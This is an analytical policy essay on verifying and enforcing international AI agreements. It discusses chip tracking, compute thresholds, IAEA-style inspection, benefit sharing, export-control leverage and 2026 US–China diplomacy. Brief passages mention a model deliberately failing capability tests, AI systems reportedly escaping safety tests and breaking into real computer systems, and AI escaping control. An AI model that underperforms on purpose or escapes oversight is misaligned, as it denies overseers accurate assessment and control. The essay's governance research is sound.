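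*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check that developers trained and ran their declared models as they reported, that those models pass whatever tests the treaty requires, that known data centres are doing no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It has six "layers", each meant to be able to reveal a violation on its own.

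| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Some exist, but nobody has shown that they can resist a hostile state |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Designs and first pilots |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measure power use and similar signals, to check that the declared work accounts for all the work done | Technical problems unsolved |
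| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Could start soon; effect unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon; effect unclear |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists; other states find it hard to check |

If each layer had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, all six together would have a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁶). But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The three layers that could start soonest all depend to some extent on people talking, so their combined chance is lower than it would be if they were independent.

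*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with how to find the chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Later, a server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 km of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

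A chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack or visibly changing, so counting chips is not enough. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records everything its chips do and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work to see whether the results match the records. The inspectors then assess whether the unchecked chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run. If a data centre falsified 1 percent of its records and inspectors reran 100 pieces of work, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

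A cruder method limits the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions only takes in and sends out a little text. Inspectors could let a data centre link its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could then serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment.

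Most of the other methods are years away. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expect that separate devices attached to existing chips could be ready within months of focused work, but that new features inside chips would take several years. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. These include meters inside chips that count operations, and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model.

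Engineers began building some of these devices in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's own pilot, which uses network taps and reruns work on a rack of Nvidia chips. At another company, Lucid Computing, a government-funded team is trying to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a tap that rival states could both trust. Amodo's pilot and this design are both far from a system that covers millions of chips. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support such tools because, it said, the world still lacks them.

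### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed and the strictest of the 2025 proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The ban would cover a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

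Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips with the help of sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips, because no remote method is reliable enough yet.

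An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a group of 16 would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. But twenty such groups could together reach 10²⁴ in 90 days if they could train one model efficiently over the internet. Their 320 chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a state. The draft would therefore depend on knowing who owns even small groups of chips.

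Scher and colleagues think the draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on operations does not stop models from improving in other ways. This restriction is harder to verify than any rule involving chips, because a researcher can develop a new method with little equipment, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

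### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 individual IAEA tools and discusses three of them in detail.

The first is the IAEA's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates this highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting, in which states tell the agency more than they have to, is rated medium, since AI companies already publish some information about their models. The inventory list, which itemises all the material in a nuclear plant, would for AI cover every chip and server in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no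 international body has the power to demand such a list.

The easiest tools to copy are thus also the easiest for a cheat to avoid. They still have some value, since an exile group's public announcement exposed Iran's secret nuclear plants in 2002. But IAEA inspectors can tell that material is missing from a declared plant only because they have an inventory to check against, and the AI version of that inventory is the tool furthest from being ready.

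Governments are reluctant to accuse each other, which has left the chemical treaty's challenge inspections unused. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari after a workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, proposes that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing services for signs of such patterns.

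The wider design draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors 47 percent of the time, and these organisations relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. These figures describe what negotiators chose and don't measure which choice worked better.

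An automatic trigger would spare a government the embarrassment of accusing another, but it needs reliable detection. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates. At that rate, each check of 1,000 large data centres would still produce about 50 wrong answers. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee inspectors access. When the IAEA's own laboratory found that North Korea was hiding plutonium production, North Korea refused to let inspectors see the suspected sites.

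### A significant quantity of chips

IAEA inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. An AI treaty would need a similar figure for chips, but proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban large training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

Suppose a treaty bans runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), completes

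10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The banned run therefore needs 10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips. A state willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Nobody can be sure how fast this will continue, so the table shows how many chips a 90-day run would need under three assumed rates.

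| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Fivefold | 32,000 | 6,400 | 1,300 | 260 |

A limit of 8 kg of plutonium will mean the same thing in three years, but a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow more capable models every year. If a treaty lowered the limit to prevent this, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The starting limit would also be less certain, because physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

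Whether outsiders can find a hidden site depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can usually detect a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. At the threefold rate, the 90-day run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 13 months.

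The 10,000-chip line is uncertain. It relies mainly on one open-source program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think others could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The government could also divide 32,000 chips among five buildings, at some loss of efficiency.

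Tracking chips may be easier than searching for buildings, provided inspectors know how many chips exist. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as an H100, a million would be enough for about 31 of the 90-day runs at once. Even a 1 percent error in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, or six significant quantities. Large plutonium plants have a similar problem, because small measurement errors there can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. But chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors should be able to count them far more accurately than they can measure liquids and powders.

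Known data centres also become harder to check as the compute needed for a banned run falls. A site with 100,000 chips can do nine million chip-days of work in 90 days, and the banned run needs about 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that 68 percent of the chip time went to permitted work, they have ruled out a violation, because too little time remains for the banned run. After two years of compute needs falling at the threefold rate, they would have to confirm more than 96 percent.

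### Copies, ordinary uses and dangerous abilities

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is valuable too. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support copying nuclear inspections for AI.

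The most basic difference from plutonium is that a trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it as often as he likes. Inspectors can dismantle a secret enrichment plant and then watch the site, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a forbidden model is gone. Amodo is developing a way to show that a machine's memory has been wiped, but this would not show whether copies remain on other machines.

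Supporters of verification reply that a copy of a model is of limited use without chips to run it on. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping powerful models inside closely monitored data centres with very strong security. This could control how many copies run at once, but only while the security holds. After one successful theft, the model could be run where nobody is monitoring, and running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspection therefore has to prevent the training of a forbidden model, since finding it afterwards may be too late.

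Ordinary and harmful AI also use the same chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast these chips, which can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, with sarin, which has no civilian use. The difference is smaller than this example suggests, because the chemical treaty also covers chemicals with civilian uses, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Nuclear inspectors measure the uranium's enrichment level to tell reactor fuel from bomb material.

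No comparable measurement exists for a model's ability to do harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points to the sensor that INF Treaty inspectors used to tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones. The sensor measured neutrons from the warheads, and both governments could agree on what the reading meant. Researchers studying the inside of AI models have no method yet that experts would accept as equally conclusive. Developers can test a model's behaviour instead, but a model that fails to design a weapon in a test may still be able to design one, and it may have failed on purpose.

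Baker and colleagues accept this limitation. They distinguish checking that a developer followed a technical rule, such as a limit on computing operations, from showing that the rule prevents harm, and they attempt only the first. This is reasonable, because nuclear inspectors also track material instead of trying to judge a government's intentions. But tracking material is a much better substitute than limiting compute. A country without plutonium or highly enriched uranium cannot build a nuclear bomb, while a developer that stays under a compute limit may still produce a dangerous model by using a better method.

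### Protecting secrets

A government that lets inspectors examine its data centres may expose its companies' methods and its own military work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that this trade-off between openness and security could produce a treaty that leaves out whatever is hardest to check. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly cover the largest data centres and leave out small ones.

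Daley adds that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better software lets inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but it also lets them infer more about a rival's research. If the two sides agree to hide more of the data, some doubt about compliance remains, and the treaty's opponents can use that doubt to demand further inspections.

Harack and colleagues think cryptography could greatly reduce this problem. While a data centre runs, its equipment would create a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but if the owner later produces the data, anyone can check that it matches. The two governments would also jointly build a separate data centre that neither controls. The owner would send encrypted data there, and the machines would confirm that it matches the earlier codes and test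 it against the treaty's rules. The inspectors would learn only whether it passed.

The scheme resembles the neutral inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman proposed for weapons. It would work only if both sides trusted the equipment. Inspectors cannot examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they could not rule out a hidden circuit that leaks secrets or falsifies results. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to run the checks on separate, simpler devices that rivals could manufacture together. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the security features in existing AI chips could withstand a well-funded intelligence agency.

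Commercial secrets seem manageable if the devices work, but military secrets are a harder problem. Baker is right that the superpowers revealed where their missiles were, but they did not let each other see what their command computers were doing, and inspectors of military AI might need to know something close to that. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment now, so that inspectors could one day visit the data centres without seeing that equipment.

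### Inspection that arrives in time

Nuclear inspectors could build up their methods over decades because the technology changed slowly. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures. They would also be hard to recruit, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

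Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given run fell threefold each year over that time, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 76. The meters would still work, since each one monitors its own chip. But a state would need to hide only a few racks of old chips without meters, which today's detection methods would almost certainly miss. A register of existing chips is therefore more urgent than a better chip, because more chips go untraced every year without a register.

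Governments could also begin with a rule that tolerates some uncertainty. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, rather than ban them. The declarations would give each country some warning of what the other was building. An undetected run would do less damage to such an agreement than to a ban, for the same reason that a limit of a hundred warheads is easier to verify than a limit of zero. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, also favour turning broad goals into specific claims that each side can check. They note that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and industry.

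## Would benefits, reputation and pressure hold states to an AI agreement?

Inspection deters a government from cheating only if it would lose something by being caught. That loss is L in the formula for deterring cheats. States that broke the nuclear rules risked losing reactor fuel, an ally's protection and other governments' trust. Breaking an AI agreement would have to bring similarly serious losses, above all for the United States and China, because they build the most capable models.

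### What members could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that the leading AI countries could share: the means of building AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers; access to finished models, free or at a lower price; and money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

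A treaty could reserve these benefits for countries that join and follow its rules. Dennis and colleagues argue that this could win over governments that expect safety rules to hold back their AI industries. It might also slow a race, because a country that expects a share of the gains loses less by coming second.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security set out a version of this bargain in 2023, in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Governments would track advanced chips and license the data centres that train powerful models. Countries that accepted these controls would get easier access to the models over the internet, where the supplier can monitor their use. Scientists could use a model for research, but nobody could use it to make biological weapons.

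*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a shared project whose members would jointly buy one of the world's most powerful computing clusters and train a frontier model on it. Licensed organisations could then adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. The cluster would need enough security to keep out foreign intelligence agencies.

Providing AI models over the internet gives a supplier even more leverage than providing reactor fuel does, because a company can close an account in seconds. A downloaded model is more like nuclear training, because nobody can take it back. Scharre worries most that one leak could make a controlled model downloadable.

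The United States showed how quickly it could cut off access in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The European AI Forum, an industry group, took the episode as proof that Europe needed its own technology in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026).

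The countries that lost access had not broken any agreement, and this weakens the case for benefit-sharing. Suppose a government values access at 20 but thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing it whatever it does. Cheating then puts only 10 in expected value at risk. For the threat of a cut-off to work, members also need to trust that they will keep their access if they comply.

### Would the market provide them anyway?

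Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy doubts that an international AI agency would have much to offer. He told CyberScoop that he liked the idea of an agency that spread the benefits of AI, but saw no clear "market failure" for it to correct. Few countries can build a reactor without foreign help, whereas AI companies want customers everywhere.

Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. By the time they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using the best commercial models was falling. But moderate use of one leading model still cost about $18 a month, or about 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Many countries also lack reliable electricity and internet connections. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that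 AI could leave out billions of people.

The countries that most need help getting AI are the least able to build a dangerous model. Cheap access to chips and models might persuade them to join, much as the IAEA's help with medicine and farming attracts countries with no interest in a bomb. It would do little to restrain the few states that could break the agreement by building a dangerous model. Those states want the best chips and models, which the United States least wants to give away.

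Freely downloadable models reduce the value of access further. In 2023 CyberScoop reported that leading laboratories were abandoning open release, which made Scharre's plan look more practical. Since then, Chinese developers have released strong models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

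Suppose access to the best American models is worth 100 to a country, and a free model seven months older is worth 80. If the country lost access, it could switch to the free model and would be only 20 worse off. If it would gain 30 by cheating undetected and faced no other penalty for being caught, inspectors would need a 60 percent chance of catching the country to deter it (30/50). Without the free model, they would need only a 23 percent chance (30/130).

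A benefit-sharing scheme led by the United States alone would therefore compete with free Chinese models. Washington and Beijing could agree to stop developers from publishing models above a certain level, but they could not recall the copies people have already downloaded. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also discusses limiting trade with countries that lack a safety certificate, as the chemical treaty does with non-members. Such limits would give a country more to lose by staying out, even if it could download a good model for free.

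Sharing is hardest between rivals. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. A country just behind the leader still hopes to be first, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

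A lead of seven months may be too small for such a deal. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can narrow the gap and make the trailing country more willing to race. The safest technologies to share with a rival are probably those that protect both sides, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, though even this can help an attacker.

### Chips as leverage

The best case for outside pressure on AI is that chip supply is even more concentrated than nuclear fuel supply. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States could together copy the rule that nuclear exporters adopted after India's first test, by selling advanced chips only to countries that opened all their large data centres to inspectors.

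A chip cut-off would work differently from a fuel cut-off, because a reactor stops when its fuel runs out but chips keep working for years. A country with 100,000 chips would still have most of them a year after its suppliers stopped selling. If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, those chips could also do about three times as much by then. The country would fall behind its rivals, but it could still train more capable models than before.

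China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, so it would still have some chips after a cut-off. If its largest data centre had a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest American one, a training run that took 30 days at the American site would take 300 days at the Chinese one.

Even a gap that wide would only slow China down. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, then after about two years the Chinese site could train the models that the American site can train now. A government could also use several sites at once.

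According to Finke, China's best models are only about seven months behind, even though China cannot buy the best American chips. Chinese developers have been able to rent computing power abroad and learn from published research, so controlling chip sales gives the United States only partial control over Chinese AI.

The US government is trying to close some of these routes. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and that it is "probably many years behind".

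If he is right about China's motives, the controls are pushing China toward the independence in chips that would eventually make them useless. France's nuclear partners had little hold over it because France had its own uranium and reactors. China is much further from self-sufficiency in chips, so the United States has leverage for now, but that leverage may not last as long as an agreement would need to.

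The controls also give China little reason at present to accept limits on AI. The United States denies China the best chips regardless of what China does about safety, so China would not get them by showing restraint, and it has fewer chips to lose if it refuses limits. The United States could offer better chips in return for inspections and limits on training. But Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and selling China better chips would shrink that lead.

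### Who could press the strongest states?

China has some leverage over the United States. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and supplies to the United States fell. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. Each country can hurt the other, but both have done so mainly in disputes over trade and technology. Using this leverage over AI safety would put their trade truce at risk.

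American allies are unlikely to go beyond persuasion in pressing the United States to keep to an AI agreement. They could in theory withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but most of them rely on the United States for defence, and several already help it enforce its controls on China.

The strongest threat either power can make is probably to respond in kind. If one side broke a limit on training, the other would start training too, just as Russia and the United States each kept to New START's limits knowing that the other could also build more. But the threat deters less as the gain from cheating grows. In the earlier example of a deeper treaty, where cheating brought a payoff of 9, a government complied if it valued the next round at least 62.5 percent as much as the present one. If cheating brought 31, that figure would rise to 90 percent.

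The threat of retaliation can hold states to an agreement only if they expect to deal with each other later on similar terms. A government might believe that the first country to build superhuman AI will gain a lead that nobody can reverse, and so have little reason to fear retaliation. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had limited a technology that they thought very important for their security and could not replace with another weapon. The ABM Treaty is close to an exception, but both sides could give up missile defences because they still had enough missiles to deter an attack.

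Pressure would work much better on other countries than on the United States and China. If those two agreed on limits, they could deny chips to countries that refused to join, as the United States and the Soviet Union denied their allies the bomb. Finke expects members of an AI agreement to press outsiders in this way, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten members too.

Pax Silica, an American-led network, already brings chip suppliers together, and the European Union joined it in June 2026. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, who presents the network as a way to manage the AI economy and an alternative to the UN's digital agreement. Pax Silica's members could one day make safety a condition of trade, but for now they are cooperating to develop and supply AI.

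### When reputation is the main restraint

Finke considers a hypothetical agreement between NATO's members and China that limits the compute anyone may use to train a model. Under some proposals, each member would hold a digital key to the others' data centres and could halt their work by withholding it. Finke assumes that no such system exists. In that case, no member could stop another, a great power would face only minor material penalties, and its main reason to comply would be that a violation would damage its reputation.

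Reputation looks like a weak restraint if the gain from cheating is large. In the earlier example of a state that broke an arms control treaty, the reputational damage was 10 if partners in every field reacted and 2 if only arms control partners did. If secretly building a more powerful AI were worth 90, inspectors would need a 90 percent chance of catching the state to deter it in the first case (90/100) and a 98 percent chance in the second (90/92).

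Finke adds that a good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it. Whether they will is uncertain, because a country whose AI could do most kinds of work might need other countries less. The same advance in AI could therefore make cheating more rewarding and a bad reputation less damaging.

Great powers have also left agreements without becoming outcasts, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty. Downs and Jones would expect this, because other states value a powerful partner too much to punish it in every field.

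Reputation could still help deter violations that are smaller or bring slower gains. American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI to the same foreign governments and businesses, and a country might lose customers if its own inspectors or allies accused it of hiding dangerous models. Reputation would restrain a government most if it wants to lead the world market and least if it thinks it is about to win a decisive race.

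### A five-year agreement

Finke also asks how a limit on AI should end. The limit ought to rise once developers can build more powerful models safely, but governments may disagree about when that is. Finke examined eight agreements and related treaties, including the NPT, START and the Paris climate agreement, and found none with conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would lapse.

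A council of experts could decide when to raise the limit, but governments might not accept its view of the risks. The limit could instead rise after a period without serious AI accidents. This condition is easy to check, but a lack of accidents under the limit is poor evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, which the members would have to approve. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

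The agreement's short term would make it easier for governments to join, since they cannot yet judge the value of what they are giving up. But a member that wanted to escape the limit could reject every set of conditions and then refuse the extension. Finke also warns that companies expecting the agreement to end might spend its last years preparing for rapid development.

A limit on compute would not stop AI from improving during those five years either. If the compute needed for a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a fixed limit would by the end allow models that would have needed 243 times the limit at the start (3⁵ = 243). The organisation might then have to recommend lowering the limit, which members would probably find much harder to accept than raising it.

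### How long should a member wait before it leaves?

Under Finke's proposal, a member could leave after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, one month more than the NPT requires. This figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement that has been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

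The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-sized data centre allows 12 months for construction, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the facility could open. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's collection of 86 international agreements.

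The calculation assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they take two months to find it, they will remain bound for two months after the outsider can start training. Faster construction would have the same effect. Better chip tracking would help, because members could see an outsider collecting chips before it began to build.

A four-month notice period favors a member that wants to leave over those that stay. A large training run might take 90 days, so a government could secretly begin a forbidden run on the day it gave notice and finish it a month before it was legally free to start. To catch this, inspectors would need full access throughout the notice period, when the departing government would have the most reason to keep them out.

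If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is a doubtful model, because a great power without a legal way out can still cheat or leave. The treaty barred members from leaving for many years, but several broke its limits, and Japan gave notice as soon as doing so suited its plans for a larger navy.

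### Who could challenge the inspectors?

Governments may also refuse an agreement they think is unfair to them. In 2026 a team at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, studied 128 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. For each agreement, the team recorded the power to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and members' power to contest findings. Agreements with stronger inspection powers imposed heavier burdens, almost in step, but members' power to contest findings did not increase to match.

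The team also found that treaties between two parties tended to combine strong inspection with heavy obligations, while treaties with many members offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect. An "IAEA for AI" with nearly every country as a member might therefore give most governments meetings and complaint procedures, and leave the few that own the chips to decide what counts as compliance.

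These figures describe the treaties' terms, which don't always match how the treaties work in practice. The NPT looks fairly mild by this method, although its inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The figures also don't show that unfair treaties lose members. Non-nuclear states have complained about the NPT for decades, but none has left over slow disarmament.

Unfairness seems to matter more when governments decide whether to join a treaty or accept new duties. India refused to join the NPT partly because it saw the treaty as discriminatory and partly because China, its rival, had nuclear weapons. A government that saw AI as a source of power might refuse an AI agreement for similar reasons, even if others argued that an AI nobody can control would endanger its makers too.

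A right to contest inspectors' findings would be useful even if every government thought the agreement fair. Detection software makes mistakes, so inspectors would sometimes wrongly accuse a data centre's owner of breaking the agreement. The owner would need a way to have independent experts repeat the analysis. A government with this right would find it easier to admit inspectors and harder to dismiss their findings.

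### Statements and commitments in 2026

Governments talked about AI far more in 2026 than before, but they have not agreed to limit it. The table separates what they said from what they promised to do.

| Month | Who took part | Result | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 86 countries, including the United States and China | Joint statement after a summit in New Delhi | Nothing binding |
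| July | UN members | First UN meeting devoted to AI governance | Nothing beyond discussion |
| September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Call for mandatory testing and international oversight | Nothing binding |
| September | United States and China | Agreement to create an incident channel and hold AI talks | A political promise, with few public details |
| November | United States and China | Understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | A political promise, with no announced way to check it |

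The New Delhi declaration had the widest support and the vaguest text. It contained only voluntary initiatives, according to the Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The UN meeting in Geneva in July had even broader participation. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an EU official called it the first time that all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI.

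The September statement is more specific. In it, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, cited recent cases in which AI systems had escaped safety tests and broken into real computer systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance.

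The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Norway, Spain, Australia and Singapore, which shows that many governments would welcome oversight. But the United States and China, which have the most capable models, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. The Netherlands, which published the text, is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. None of the demands Stanciuc lists involves using that position to pressure anyone.

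Washington and Beijing prefer to deal with each other directly. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

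On 10 November Bessent said he expected the talks to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a way for the US and China to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

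The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to install. Both sides gain from such a link, so neither needs the threat of punishment to keep it open. But a government might be tempted to hide an embarrassing accident, and nobody has announced a way to check. Supporters of small steps can cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the superpowers signed less than two months after the hotline agreement, though by then they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for years and both wanted a treaty.

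Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not describe any specific agreed safety mechanism.

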